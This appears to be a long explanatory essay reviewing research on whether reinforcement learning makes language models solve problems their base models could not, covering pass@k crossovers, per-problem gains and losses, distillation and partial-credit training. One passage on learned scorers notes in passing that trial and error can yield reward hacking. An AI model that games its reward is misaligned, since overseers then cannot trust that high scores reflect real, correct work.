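The number of possible combinations makes the argument stronger. With 1,000 skills there are a million ordered pairs, a billion ordered triples and a trillion sequences of four. The 7.1 trillion tokens used to pre-train Instella-MoE would make about 7 billion passages of 1,000 tokens each. If every passage showed one combination and the data covered them evenly, each pair would appear thousands of times and each triple about seven times, but fewer than 1% of the sequences of four would appear at all.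 Real text repeats popular combinations and omits many others, so some shorter combinations would be missing too. Still, a model that handles an unusual pair of skills may well have been trained on that pair, so the argument is much stronger for longer combinations.

Arora and Goyal (2023) conclude in *A Theory for Emergence of Complex Skills in Language Models* that a model competent at even 10% of the four-skill combinations drawn from tens of thousands of skills must have acquired some that were not in its training data. Just 10,000 skills give 10^16 sequences of four, more than a thousand times the number of tokens in Instella-MoE's pre-training. The count alone does not show that any model is this competent.

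Arora and Goyal also have a theory of why competence should spread to new combinations of skills. A model that cannot tell who "they" are in "The city councilmen refused the demonstrators a permit because they feared violence" will also predict the following text badly. When developers increase both a model's size and its training data tenfold, avoidable errors of this kind fall by roughly half. Arora and Goyal show that if each passage of text requires a random handful of skills, competence at combinations improves almost as fast as competence at single skills. But writers do not choose skills at random. Medical text often involves statistics and seldom involves rhyme, so a model could make few errors on average while failing at combinations that people rarely write about.

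*Task Generalization With AutoRegressive Compositional Structure* (Abedsoltan, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) proves a separate theorem about how many tasks a learner needs to train on to master all the others. If a task has T steps and D possible operations at each step, there are D^T tasks. A suitable learner needs to train on only about D × ln(100 × D × T) of them, chosen at random. With 1,000 operations and three steps, there are a billion tasks, and training on about 12,600 would be enough. The learner then has at least a 98% chance of correctly identifying a new task from some worked examples. The theorem assumes that the learner sees every intermediate step and has unlimited examples of each training task. Training on a badly chosen set of tasks may fail even if the set includes nearly all of them.

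Combination also has no obvious limit. The Turing machine construction builds every efficient algorithm out of a few elementary operations, such as reading a symbol, writing one and moving along the tape. In this sense every new algorithm is a recombination of old steps, even one that a mathematician would call a breakthrough. However, a learner that starts from smaller steps has to find a longer sequence of them.

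### The cost of finding the right combination

The mathematician Henri Poincaré thought that anyone could make new combinations of known mathematical ideas, but that most would be worthless. "Invention is discernment, choice," he wrote, in a passage reprinted in *Henri Poincaré*, on the blog Bayesian Spectacles. With 1,000 skills there are 10^30 possible ten-step solutions. So many possibilities make memorization implausible, but they also make blind search hopeless.

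Barzilai, Wolf and Basri (2026), in *When Is Compositional Reasoning Learnable from Verifiable Rewards?*, analyzed when reinforcement learning can find the right sequence anyway. In their simplified model, the learner has a fixed list of skills and selects one at each step. Training changes how often it selects each skill but not the skills themselves, and the reward depends only on the final answer. What matters is the ratio

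(chance of a right answer if the learner selects the skill at this step) / (chance of a right answer if it does not)

Training makes the skill more common at that step if the ratio is above 1 and less common if it is below 1.

Suppose a model must select a skill at each step, and each wrong choice halves its chance of a right answer. Solutions with more correct steps then earn rewards more often. Barzilai and colleagues prove that under such conditions, the number of training rounds needed grows roughly with the square of the number of steps. Doubling the number of steps makes training about four times as long, which is far less than trying every sequence would take.

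This complicates the distinction between deepening and extending. On a ten-step problem of this kind, a base model that selects the right skill 10% of the time at each step would write the fully correct sequence about once in ten billion attempts. But it would reach the right final answer, partly by luck, about once in 400 attempts, because each step goes right or does no harm with probability 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.55, and 0.55^10 is about 0.25%. Training could use these lucky answers to build up the full method. With 1,000 attempts, pass@k would usually count the problem as one the base model could already solve, even though that model would almost never have written the trained model's method.

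Other problems give no reward for partial progress. In one of Barzilai and colleagues' examples, the learner sees a string of bits and has to say whether a secret subset of them contains an odd number of ones. It goes through the string and decides which bits to count. If even one decision is wrong, its answer is no better than a guess, so a correct decision about one bit helps only if all the others are correct too. For a string of 20 bits, the advantage of a correct decision is about one part in 500,000, and learning time can grow exponentially with the length of the string.

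Barzilai and colleagues think that ordinary reasoning problems are rarely like this, because a wrong step usually makes a right answer less likely. This is plausible for school mathematics, where each correct simplification makes the rest easier. It is less clear for a problem that depends on a single unexpected idea, if the steps toward that idea bring no reward until the whole argument works.

Training can also settle on a bad method when the base model is poor. In another example, the prompt is 1 or 2 with equal probability, and the learner writes two digits. Writing 1 twice always earns the reward, while writing 2 twice earns it only when the prompt was 1. If the learner writes 1 with probability p each time, an answer that starts with 1 succeeds with probability p, and one that starts with 2 succeeds with probability (1 − p)/2. When p is below 1/3, starting with 2 succeeds more often,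 so training reinforces the 2s and ends with a method that works half the time. The learner is able to write 1 twice, and training would have led it to do so if p had started above 1/3.

Real models often have trouble recognizing that they need to combine skills. *Can Language Models Compose Skills In-Context?* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2025) gave open models separate examples of two skills, and the models often applied only one to questions that required both. Schneier raised a different objection in August 2026, that AI was weak at building a sustained new theory, which involves working out the central objects of a problem. A proponent of the recombination view could reply that theories are long combinations too. But a theory may take years to show its value, so it is hard to reward the early steps.

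### Trial and error in games and in language

Game-playing programs show most clearly that a machine can find methods no person taught it. In 2016 AlphaGo, a program from Google DeepMind, beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best Go players. Its 37th move in the second game surprised the experts watching. AlphaGo had calculated about a 1 in 10,000 chance that a human player would choose that move, yet it turned out to be strong. AlphaGo had first learned from human games and then improved by playing against itself. Its successor, AlphaGo Zero, started from the rules alone and became even stronger.

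*ReflectionAI founder Ioannis Antonoglou*, Sequoia Capital's interview with a researcher who worked on AlphaGo, presents programs like AlphaGo as evidence that AI systems can improve by learning from experience they generate themselves. Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, believes something similar has happened with language models. In a review of 2025, he wrote that models rewarded for checkable answers "spontaneously develop strategies" that look like reasoning (quoted in Willison, 2025). He explained that people could not easily have specified in advance which strategies would suit a language model, so the model had to find what worked for it by being optimized for the reward (quoted in hsu.cy, 2025).

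AlphaGo Zero was trained differently from a language model. For any position, its neural network gives a probability for each move and an estimate of who will win. Before moving, the program searches ahead along promising lines of play and evaluates the positions they lead to. The move it selects after this search is usually better than the one the network initially rated highest. After the game, training adjusts the network so that its move probabilities better match the search results and its estimates of who will win are closer to the actual result. The improved network then makes later searches more accurate.

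The network therefore gets a specific correction for every move. In DeepSeek's recipe, by contrast, every token in a response gets the same rating, and the model does not search for a better next step. Self-play also provides an opponent that improves with the program, so the two stay about equally strong. Each side wins some of the games, so there is nearly always something to learn. A language model usually trains on a fixed list of problems and learns nothing from those it always fails or always solves. Developers can choose problems of suitable difficulty, but they have to find or generate them.

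Go is also a much smaller space to explore. A player has at most 361 points on which to place a stone, and even random play ends with a winner. A language model chooses from perhaps 100,000 tokens at each step. Random text would practically never contain a solution, so developers begin with a model that has learned from human writing. That makes right answers common enough to reward, but the model also starts by trying what people would try. The 37th move suggests that a system that starts this way can still go beyond what people would try. AlphaGo had also learned from human games, and its look-ahead chose a move that it estimated a person would be very unlikely to play.

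Karpathy is skeptical of the comparison with games. According to TBPN Digest's *andrej karpathy weighs in on whether llms are truly bitter lesson compliant* (2025), he objects that Go is a closed game with fixed rules, and he rejects the idea that animals learn everything by trial and error. A newborn zebra can run within minutes, which it could not have learned by twitching its muscles at random, so evolution must have supplied much of the skill. In an interview on the Dwarkesh Podcast, he called the field's earlier enthusiasm for reinforcement learning on games a misstep. These objections are compatible with his view of language models. Pre-training could give a model a starting point, somewhat as evolution does for an animal, and rewards could then lead it to strategies that were not in the text it was trained on.

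Scoring is a harder problem for the analogy. The rules of Go determine the winner of any finished game, however strange the moves were. Software that checks formal proofs does the same for mathematics, and tests do it to some extent for programs. No such rule exists for a legal strategy or a theory in history. Developers can train a second model to score this kind of work, but its scores become less reliable when the first model tries something new. Pan and colleagues explain that the outputs of the model in training move further from the examples the scorer was trained on, and that even a small change of wording can alter the score a lot. Trial and error will still find new methods, but some will be forms of reward hacking. For work of this kind, the argument from games therefore depends largely on whether reasoning learned on checkable problems carries over.

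## Whether reinforcement learning adds solutions the base model could not find

AlphaGo Zero improved far beyond its starting point by trial and error. If reinforcement learning on checkable answers improved language models in the same way, a trained model should solve problems that its base model cannot solve in any number of attempts. Yue and colleagues tested this in 2025 and found that, with enough attempts, the base models solved more problems than the trained ones.

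Later studies also found that reinforcement learning adds few new solutions, at least in models small enough for outside researchers to test. But they found smaller and less consistent losses than the first results suggested, and they showed that part of the apparent gain comes from shorter or tidier answers.

### How a base model overtakes a trained one

Yue and colleagues compared publicly released models with the exact base models their developers had started from. For mathematics, the base models were four of Alibaba's Qwen2.5 models and one of Meta's Llama models, with 7 to 32 billion weights. Most of the trained versions came from SimpleRL-Zoo, a project that rewarded correct answers to school and competition problems without any imitation stage. The six test sets ranged from GSM8K, which contains grade-school word problems, to the 2024 AIME. Both versions of a model received the same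 prompt, with no worked examples, and could write up to 16,384 tokens. Each version had at least 128 attempts per problem, and 1,024 on the hardest sets.

The trained models were ahead with one attempt, but the base models overtook them as the number of attempts rose into the tens or hundreds. On Minerva, a set of 272 university-level problems in science and mathematics, the 32-billion-weight base model was about 9 points ahead at 128 attempts. Two other trained models were nearly 30 points ahead of their base models on the AIME with one attempt, but fell behind with more. Yue and colleagues saw the same pattern in programming and in mathematics problems with pictures.

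An invented example shows how this can happen. Suppose a base model can solve 80% of the problems in a test, but succeeds on 2% of its attempts at each of those. After training, the model can solve 60% of the problems, but succeeds on 90% of its attempts at each of those. With k attempts per problem, the base model solves on average 80% × (1 − 0.98^k) of the test, and the trained model 60% × (1 − 0.1^k).

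| Attempts per problem | Base model | Trained model |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.6% | 54% |
| 10 | 14.6% | 60% |
| 50 | 50.9% | 60% |
| 69 | 60.2% | 60% |
| 100 | 69.4% | 60% |
| 256 | 79.5% | 60% |

With one attempt per problem, the trained model scores 52 points higher than the base model, but the base model overtakes it at the 69th attempt. Extra attempts hardly help the trained model, because it solves a problem within the first few attempts or not at all. The trained model is still much better for anyone who wants a single answer.

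Yue and colleagues also trained a 7-billion-weight Qwen model themselves and tested it at several stages on 821 competition problems kept out of training.

| Training steps | Solved with 1 attempt | Solved with 256 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (base model) | 10.2% | 69.1% |
| 150 | 25.1% | 68.3% |
| 300 | 27.1% | 66.6% |
| 450 | 28.3% | 63.9% |

The first 150 training steps produced most of the improvement at one attempt and lowered the score at 256 attempts by less than a point. The next 300 steps added about 3 points at one attempt but lowered the score at 256 attempts by more than 4. However, on MATH-500, a set of 500 easier competition problems, the model trained for 150 steps still scored slightly higher than the base model at 256 attempts (97.2% against 96.2%). Five other reinforcement learning algorithms gave similar results.

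### Right answers and right reasoning

One objection is that a model given hundreds of attempts can guess the right answer. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so random guessing would find the right one within 1,024 attempts about 64% of the time. If base models guess more varied answers than trained models do, some of the correct answers they reach only after many attempts may involve no valid reasoning.

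Yue and colleagues checked whether the base model was reaching correct answers by luck. They read each model's solutions to the hardest GSM8K problems it had solved, those it got right on fewer than 5% of its attempts. The base model had at least one valid chain of thought for 24 of 25 such problems, and the trained model for 23 of 25. For the AIME, they first removed problems that the base model could occasionally answer without writing any reasoning. Among the hardest remaining problems that each model had solved, the base model had a valid chain for 5 of 6 and the trained model for 4 of 6. These samples are small, but they give no sign that the base model relied more on luck. Guessing is also very unlikely to explain the programming results, since a program has to pass a whole set of tests.

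One of the solutions they present as correct shows how hard this is to judge. The problem gives the number of residents who own each of four things, and how many own exactly two or exactly three, and asks how many own all four. The base model first got a negative number, noted that this was impossible and started again. Its second attempt ended in the equation 900 = 1,924, which it also rejected. Its third gave 73, the right answer, but only because two errors cancelled out. The model added up the four groups of owners to get 1,924 instead of 2,024, and later used 805 where it needed 905. The base model clearly checked its work and had a suitable equation, but it reached 73 partly by luck.

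Other researchers have replied that training increases how often a model reaches its answer by valid reasoning. *When Pass@k Crossovers Are Real* (Chen Yang, 2026) discusses this point. The two findings are compatible, because a trained model can reason correctly much more often even if the base model reasons correctly at least once on more problems.

### Gains and losses, problem by problem

Pass@k doesn't show whether a trained model solves problems that its base model could not, because a model that gains ten problems and loses thirty has the same score as one that gains none and loses twenty. To find new solutions, researchers have to compare the base and trained models on each problem. Yue and colleagues did this for the 2024 AIME. The 7-billion-weight base model solved 23 of the 30 problems at least once, and its trained version solved 19, all of them among the 23. On a sample of programming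 problems, the trained model solved 20, including one that its base model did not.

Yue and colleagues also measured the probability the base model assigned to each token of the trained model's solutions. On two AIME problems picked at random, these solutions were about as probable as the ones the base model was most likely to generate. Two problems are weak evidence for their broad conclusion that all of the trained models' reasoning paths already existed in the base models.

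Wu, Xuan and colleagues (2025), in *The Invisible Leash?*, made the same comparison on a much larger scale. Their main subject was ProRL, a model with 1.5 billion weights that had gone through an unusually long course of reinforcement learning. Several of ProRL's developers were among the researchers. They gave each version between 1,024 and 16,384 attempts per question, depending on the test. For the second release of ProRL, the results were:

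| Who solved the question | Mathematics | Other subjects |
|---|---|---|
| Both versions | 1,349 | 1,039 |
| Only the trained model | 9 | 39 |
| Only the base model | 62 | 113 |
| Neither | 127 | 666 |

The model therefore gained 48 questions through training and lost 175. Losses also outnumbered gains in all seven other trained models that Wu and colleagues examined, though the numbers were small in the two largest, which have 14 billion weights each. One gained 8 questions and lost 23, and the other gained 16 and lost 23.

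Some of these gains and losses must be due to chance, since either version may miss a problem it can occasionally solve. But if the two versions could solve equally many problems, chance should produce about as many gains as losses, rather than 48 and 175.

The totals also hide very different kinds of improvement. On a hard set of graph-coloring puzzles, ProRL solved 96% with one attempt and its base model 12%, yet both solved every puzzle within 2,048 attempts, so training deepened an ability the base model already had. On puzzles about counting animals' legs, ProRL solved 28% with one attempt and the base model 4%, but with 1,024 attempts ProRL solved 30% and the base model 40%. On a few other kinds of puzzle, ProRL stayed ahead at the largest number of attempts tested, which suggests that training extended what it could solve there.

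### Which crossovers hold up

At large k, the gap between two models can depend on a few dozen problems, and a different selection of problems might reverse it. Chen Yang therefore set a stricter standard, counting a crossover only if the data supported both a lead for the trained model at small k and a lead for the base model at larger k, after allowing for chance in the selection of problems.

Yang retested four of the SimpleRL-Zoo models that Yue and colleagues had used, on a different mix of 1,000 problems. All four pairs of curves crossed, at between 25 and 74 attempts, but only the crossover for the 7-billion-weight Qwen model met the standard, and it did so narrowly. The other three crossovers may still be real, since Yang estimated that a test with 1,000 problems would detect another model's small late loss only about 21% of the time.

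The limit on response length mattered as much as the number of problems. A response that reaches the limit before giving an answer counts as wrong. Yang tested DeepScaleR, a trained model with 1.5 billion weights, on the same problems under three limits. At about 8,000 tokens, the base model ran out of space on 31% of its attempts and DeepScaleR on 12%, and the curves did not cross. At about 32,000 tokens, hardly any attempts ran out of space, and the crossover met the standard. In this case, the tight limit hid a crossover by cutting off more of the base model's attempts, so correcting for it strengthens the conclusion of Yue and colleagues.

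For a cleaner test, Yang assembled 1,060 competition problems, removed any that appeared in DeepScaleR's training set, and allowed about 32,000 tokens and 128 attempts per problem. In the table, a positive number means the trained model outperformed its base model. The last two columns show the number of problems that only one of the two models solved.

| Trained model | Lead at 1 attempt (points) | Lead at 128 attempts (points) | Problems gained | Problems lost |
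|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepScaleR, 1.5 billion weights | +7.6 | −2.0 | 12 | 33 |
| ProRL, 1.5 billion | +11.4 | −2.1 | 11 | 33 |
| AceReason, 7 billion | +5.3 | +0.8 | 22 | 14 |
| Skywork-OR1, 7 billion | +3.7 | −0.1 | 21 | 22 |

Both smaller models met the standard for a crossover, but neither larger one did, so this kind of training does not always produce one. Where a crossover did occur, it involved about 3% of the problems, a much milder effect than in the invented example.

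Yang also found that training made some hard problems easier and others harder. The base model solved each of two AIME problems on 14 of 128 attempts. After training, ProRL solved one of them on 105 attempts and the other on none. DeepScaleR lost (never solved) 59% of the problems that its base model had solved exactly once, but its success rate on the rest was typically seven times the base model's. When Yang removed the 33 lost problems from each comparison, both crossovers disappeared.

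On these lost problems, more than half of the trained models' attempts ended in the same wrong answer. The models did not run out of space or fail to state an answer. In one case, a trained model wrote that some regions it had counted overlapped, which was the key to the right answer. It then wrote "perhaps the initial calculation is correct" and returned to the answer that ignored the overlap, which it gave on 125 of 128 attempts. Yang also gave ProRL the first 4,096 tokens of a correct solution to each of nine problems it kept failing. ProRL then reached the right answer only 17% of the time.

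This looks like a practical case of training settling on a bad method, which Barzilai and colleagues had shown to be possible in theory. If a rare correct solution does not appear in a group of attempts, training does not reinforce it, and updates from other problems can make it less likely.

### Finishing, reliability and reach

Developers usually report accuracy on a single attempt. Shan Yang (2026), in *What Outcome RL Buys*, divided the improvement in single-attempt accuracy into three parts:

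- *Finishing* is giving an answer before the token limit more often.
- *Reliability* is being right more often once the model has finished.
- *Reach* is solving problems that the base model finished eight times and got wrong every time. Yang subtracts the reverse, meaning the base model's successes on problems that the trained model got wrong eight times.

Leaving reach aside, accuracy is the share of attempts that finish multiplied by reliability, the share of finished attempts that are right. Suppose a base model finishes 60% of its attempts and gets half of those right, so its accuracy is 30%. After training, it finishes 90% and gets 60% of those right, so its accuracy is 54%. In Yang's calculation, 18 points of the 24-point gain come from finishing more attempts ((0.9 − 0.6) × 0.6), and 6 come from higher reliability (0.6 × (0.6 − 0.5)).

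Yang applied this to 20 released models with 1.5 to 32 billion weights, using physics and mathematics problems. All 20 had started from models that already wrote long chains of thought. With limits of about 4,000 and 8,000 tokens, finishing within the limit accounted for 82% of the change in accuracy. Most of this advantage disappeared when the base models were allowed more tokens. On problems where the trained models had done better at 4,000 tokens, raising the limit to 64,000 increased the base models' accuracy from 44% to 80%, above the trained models' 68%.

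For 16 of the 20 models, the base model nearly always finished within the limit its developers had used in training. Reliability on physics rose in all 16, by an average of 3.2 points, while finishing more often added only 0.2 points. Their developers had trained them almost entirely on mathematics, so the gain in reliability carried over to another subject.

Reach never exceeded 2.1 points on any of the four problem sets. But reach counts problems gained minus problems lost, so it could be close to zero even if a model had gained and lost many. Yang therefore examined 144 physics problems that only the trained model had solved. For 121 of them, Yang drew 56 more attempts from the base model, which solved 87. When Yang generated fresh answers, another 22 were no longer solved only by the trained model. In 9 more, the answers differed only in form, which left 3. Yang checked the other 23 problems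 by reading them, which added 2. In total, 5 of the 144 (3.5%) held up as problems that only the trained model could solve.

Yang's definition of reach excludes problems that the base model never solved if it left some attempts unfinished. Yang counts the trained model's success on these problems as finishing or reliability instead. They made up about a tenth of the gain where the base model usually finished and about a third where it often did not. Given 64,000 tokens, the base models solved fewer than half of these problems that the trained models had solved. If Yang had counted all of them as unsolved by the base model, reach would have risen above 2 points for only one model, the second release of ProRL, where it would have been 6.7.

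Yang also looked for new steps within the solutions. In 26 cases where the base model was sometimes right and the trained model was right more often, a language model picked out the step that made the difference. In every case, the base model had written that step in some of its attempts. In 17 of the 26, it had also written the step in failed attempts but had not carried it through. This check partly addresses a weakness of pass@k, which counts a right answer even if the base model never used the trained model's method. But a base model that has written every step at some point may still be unable to combine them. If new methods are mostly combinations of familiar steps, a search for unfamiliar steps would miss them.

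Du, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?*, found that much of an early gain in accuracy can come from formatting answers correctly. They trained a small Qwen model and graded it both strictly, requiring the answer to appear between the right markers, and leniently, ignoring the markers. Training strengthened patterns of internal activity connected with arithmetic symbols, line breaks and the start of new steps. Adding these patterns artificially to the untrained model raised its strict accuracy from 5.0% to 19.2%, about the same as the trained model's 17.5%, but changed its lenient accuracy only modestly. Much longer training raised lenient accuracy from 30.0% to 40.8%, so reinforcement learning also improved the reasoning, but more slowly.

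Du and colleagues also tested whether the problems a model solves after training had been out of its reach before. They found 29 GSM8K problems that another small Qwen model got wrong before training and right afterwards, judged by its single most probable answer. When they gave the untrained model 64 attempts at each problem, it solved all 29. This is not very surprising, because these are grade-school problems and the untrained model was already right on 23.5% of its random attempts at them. The experiment shows how easily single-answer accuracy can make an old ability look new, but it provides little evidence about hard problems.

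### A few hundred choices in a long solution

Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, tried to find the places in a solution where training makes a difference. They studied a Qwen model with 4 billion weights on 120 AIME problems, where reinforcement learning had raised its accuracy from 10.0% to 19.3%.

The main experiment combined the two versions of the model. At each step, the program compared the tokens that the two versions rated most probable. If they matched, it sampled the next token from the base model as usual; otherwise, it used the trained model's choice. The trained model supplied only about 4% of the tokens, yet the combination scored 18.4%, recovering 90.5% of the gain.

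Every combined solution began with "Alright," the trained model's usual opening. Making the base model begin with that word, with no other help, raised its accuracy to 13.2%, a rise equal to 35% of the gain. The word probably leads the model to continue in a style with more careful reasoning, since it is hard to see how one word could contain any mathematics. This part of the gain is clearly a case of deepening.

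The remaining choices are harder to interpret. The combined solutions averaged 6,217 tokens, so 4% is about 250 interventions per solution, which could supply a great deal of knowledge. When Zhang and colleagues instead used the base model's most probable token at the points of disagreement, accuracy reached only 14.7%. The improvement therefore depended on the trained model's choices, and the experiment does not show that the base model could have made them alone.

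Literal sharpening did not explain the gain either. *Reasoning with Sampling* had reported that this method, which makes a base model's likely text even more likely, performed nearly as well as reinforcement learning. Zhang and colleagues found that it raised accuracy on MATH-500 only from 71.1% to 73.5%, while reinforcement learning reached 84.4%. It gave no consistent improvement on the AIME. Reinforcement learning is therefore more selective than literal sharpening.

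The same seems to be true of checking and backtracking. The base model wrote "Wait" about 0.3 times per solution and the trained model 5.7 times. Base models can evidently interrupt and correct themselves, as the one in the problem about the town's residents did. Zhang and colleagues also cite several earlier studies that found base models backtracking and verifying their work. But inserting "Wait" by a fixed rule lowered accuracy from 10.0% to 4.5%. Zhang and colleagues suggest that training may help a model recognize when its reasoning has gone wrong. Shan Yang ran a separate experiment on a model that already wrote long chains of thought. Reinforcement learning halved the number of words such as "wait" and "actually" without changing reliability on problems the model finished both before and after training, so more visible self-correction is a poor measure of better reasoning.

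The combined model also kept some of the variety that training usually removes. With 256 attempts, it solved 67.5% of the problems, compared with 61.4% for the trained model and 61.6% for the base model. Its lead over the trained model is statistically significant, but its lead over the base model could be due to chance. Developers might therefore be able to keep most of the accuracy gain while losing fewer rare solutions.

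### What imitation adds

Yue and colleagues found a different pattern with distillation, in which a model learns from a stronger one. DeepSeek had trained a 7-billion-weight Qwen model on solutions written by R1, and this model solved clearly more problems than its base model at every number of attempts tested. Yue and colleagues concluded that distillation can give a model new patterns of reasoning, whereas current reinforcement learning cannot.

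Two later, better-controlled experiments support the contrast. Wu and colleagues trained the same base model on the same problems, once with reinforcement learning and once with supervised fine-tuning. On Minerva, with one attempt per problem, reinforcement learning solved 40.8% and supervised fine-tuning 36.0%. With 256 attempts, supervised fine-tuning solved 66.9%, the base model 63.2%, and reinforcement learning 55.2%. Chen Yang trained a 1.5-billion-weight model with four variants of reinforcement learning and once by imitation, then tested every version on 3,000 problems, allowing up to 4,096 attempts on the hard ones. The reinforcement learning versions fell behind the base model after about 200 attempts and ended up solving 10 to 17 fewer problems. The version trained by imitation solved 24 more than the base model, although its improvement at one attempt was only about half that of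 the reinforcement learning versions.

Yue and colleagues attribute the difference to where the two methods get their examples. In reinforcement learning, a model learns only from its own attempts, and those that differ greatly from what it normally writes are mostly nonsense and earn no reward. A teacher model's solutions can include reasoning outside the range of what the model normally writes.

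Comparing a distilled small model with its teacher does not show whether reinforcement learning can discover anything new, because it leaves open how the teacher acquired its reasoning. The teacher, R1, was trained partly by reinforcement learning, starting from a much larger base model. That base model may already have been able to reason this way, and training made it do so reliably. Or training may have developed abilities in the large model that it could not have developed in the small one.

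### Familiar subjects and small models

Most of these tests used mathematics, and base models were probably trained on a great deal of it. If pre-training already covered the relevant methods, reinforcement learning had little left to add. Wu and colleagues mention an objection others have raised, that the base models may catch up only in fields where their pre-training was strong.

Their results give it some support. Of the 48 questions that the second release of ProRL gained, 39 were outside mathematics. New questions made up 3.6% of its successes there, compared with 0.7% in mathematics. But the model also lost more questions outside mathematics than it gained. There is another hint in the results for a weaker base model with 1 billion weights, which gained 83 mathematics questions and lost 104 after reinforcement learning, a far larger turnover than in the other models. However, it had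 only 256 attempts per question, so more of these changes may be chance. A proper test would compare subjects by how much of each was in the pre-training data, which researchers cannot do for models whose developers keep that data private.

Size is a more serious limitation. None of the models in these comparisons had more than 32 billion weights, and most had 7 billion or fewer. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google do not release the base versions of their leading models, so outsiders cannot repeat the experiments on them. The limited evidence on size is mixed. The two 7-billion-weight models in Chen Yang's clean test did not show the losses seen in the smaller ones. Four of the five largest models in Shan Yang's study showed more reach on physics than any smaller model, at 0.9 to 1.3 points, but the grading had inflated some of these figures. A grader that accepted more ways of writing an answer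 cut the 32-billion-weight model's reach from 1.3 points to 0.4.

The amount of training also differs, with Yue and colleagues stopping their run at 450 steps and DeepSeek training R1-Zero for 10,400. Among the models Shan Yang examined, longer training was not associated with greater reach, although the second release of ProRL, trained for 3,000 steps, accounted for two of the five physics discoveries that survived checking. Yue and colleagues limited their conclusion to current methods and suggested that better exploration, more training or repeated interaction with an environment might change it.

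The choice of problems also makes new solutions hard to detect. Base models could already solve most of the mathematics problems in these tests with enough attempts, which left few that only a trained model could solve. Researchers have found clearer cases of training extending what a model can solve by building tasks that the base model always failed.

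## How training has taught models tasks they always failed

Several small models have gone from never solving a task to solving it nearly every time. In reinforcement learning on checkable answers, a model learns nothing from a problem if every attempt fails, so researchers had to work around this. Some gave credit for partly correct answers, some mixed in easier problems, and some showed the model a few worked solutions. These approaches differ greatly in how much the model must discover for itself.

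### Why failure alone teaches nothing

In DeepSeek's recipe, which rates each answer against its group, only a group with both right and wrong answers can teach the model anything. Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, work out how often a group is useful. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, the chance that a group of G attempts is mixed in this way is

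1 − (1 − p)^G − p^G

A group of 16 attempts has about an 81% chance of including at least one success when the model succeeds on 10% of its attempts, 15% when it succeeds on 1%, and 1.6% when it succeeds on 0.1%. Groups without a success contribute nothing to training, and at the lowest rate that is about 98 of every 100 groups. But a success is rated higher when it is rare. A single right answer among 15 wrong ones gets a rating of about +3.9, compared with +1 for each right answer when half the group is right. Given enough attempts, training can therefore improve a very low success rate, but it can't improve a rate of zero.

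A model can fail every attempt at a task because of a bad habit, not only because it lacks a skill. *Learning, Fast and Slow* (2026) gives an example using star graphs, in which several chains of points run outward from a center. The model gets a list of the connections and has to write out the path from the center to a named end point. With 25 chains, picking chains at random would find the right one within 16 attempts about half the time. A Qwen model with 4 billion weights solved none of 50 such problems in 16 attempts each, because it kept favoring a wrong chain.

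Rewarding individual steps does not help a model that always fails if the reward for a step still depends on eventual success. Prakash and Buvanesh (2025), in *What Can You Do When You Have Zero Rewards During RL?*, trained a Qwen model with 1.5 billion weights on star graphs with 10 chains of 10 points. Two of the methods they tried rate a step by how much it changes the chance of a right answer. Both estimate that chance by having a model continue from before the step and from after it. If no continuation succeeds, both estimates are zero and the step gets no credit. The model's success rate also stayed at zero with a third method, which encourages varied attempts.

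Prakash and Buvanesh then had stronger models, which could already solve most of these graphs, write the continuations. About half of the steps now received some credit, but the small model still learned nothing and often ended up repeating the same characters. They suspect the stronger models worked too differently for their ratings to help. A step that helps a capable model may not help one that cannot build on it.

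### Credit for partial success

Partial credit works better when a program can measure progress directly. Suppose a solution depends on nine choices, and a model gets each one right 10% of the time. It will get all nine right about once in a billion attempts. But if the score rises whenever the first choice is right, the model needs about 10 attempts to find that choice. If it keeps that choice and finds the other eight the same way, it needs about 90 attempts in total. Real training is slower, since a model that gets a choice right once may get it wrong later, but the difference is still enormous. The method requires a score that responds to each choice separately.

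In *RL Grokking Recipe*, Sun, Cao and colleagues (2025) used partial credit to teach a model a kind of puzzle it had always failed. They built a set of programming tests called DELTA, similar to *OMEGA*, which several of them had also worked on. One part of DELTA comes from Manufactoria, a 2010 computer game in which players build factories that sort robots. Each robot carries a tape of colored squares. A factory has two kinds of working parts. A puller removes a square from the front of the tape and uses the square's color to choose the robot's next stop, and a painter adds a square to the end.

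The researchers invented a text language for describing factories and wrote new puzzles for it. Players had posted solutions to the original game only as pictures, so no model could have read solutions in this language during pre-training. The prompt explained the rules and included a small example. In the main experiment's puzzles, the factory had to accept a robot if its tape contained a given sequence, such as blue, red, red, red, and reject it otherwise. A program then ran the factory on a set of test tapes.

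The model, a version of Qwen with 4 billion weights, started with a pass@128 of 0%. It failed all 12,800 attempts at the 100 test puzzles, so its average success rate was very probably below 0.03%. Each training step used 48 puzzles with 16 attempts at each, or 768 attempts in total. Even at a success rate of 0.02%, a correct factory would appear only about once every six or seven steps.

Training went as follows:

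1. With a reward only for factories that handled every test tape correctly, the model made no progress.
2. The researchers instead made the reward equal to the share of test tapes that a factory handled correctly. This share rose for about 100 steps and then leveled off, with fewer than one factory in 10,000 fully correct.
3. Starting from this partly trained model, they switched back to the all-or-nothing reward. For some 450 steps, fewer than 1% of the factories were fully correct.
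4. The success rate then shot up, and the finished model solved 100% of the test puzzles.

Partial credit alone was not enough because a bad factory can get a lot of it. For instance, a factory that rejects every robot passes every test in which the tape lacks the sequence. The all-or-nothing reward gives such factories nothing, but it can help only once a few fully correct ones have appeared. At very low success rates, doubling the rate also doubles the number of groups that provide any signal, so progress accelerates, which helps explain the sudden rise at the end.

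Sun and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning can discover strategies the base model could not carry out. They print two sample solutions, one from before training and one from after, which support the narrower claim that training helped the model carry out a plan it already had. The task was to build a factory that detects the sequence blue, red, red, red on a robot's tape. The untrained model already planned to use the textbook method, moving between states to track how much of the sequence had appeared. But it left out the labels identifying what kind of part each state is, and its factory rejected any tape that began with red, even though the sequence might come later. After training, the model followed the same plan with correct labels, and its factory went back to an earlier state after a mismatch instead of rejecting the robot.

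This counts as extending under the definitions used here, because the model could not carry out the method before. Nobody showed it a working factory, so it found the missing details by trial and error, but it did not have to find the central idea, at least in this example.

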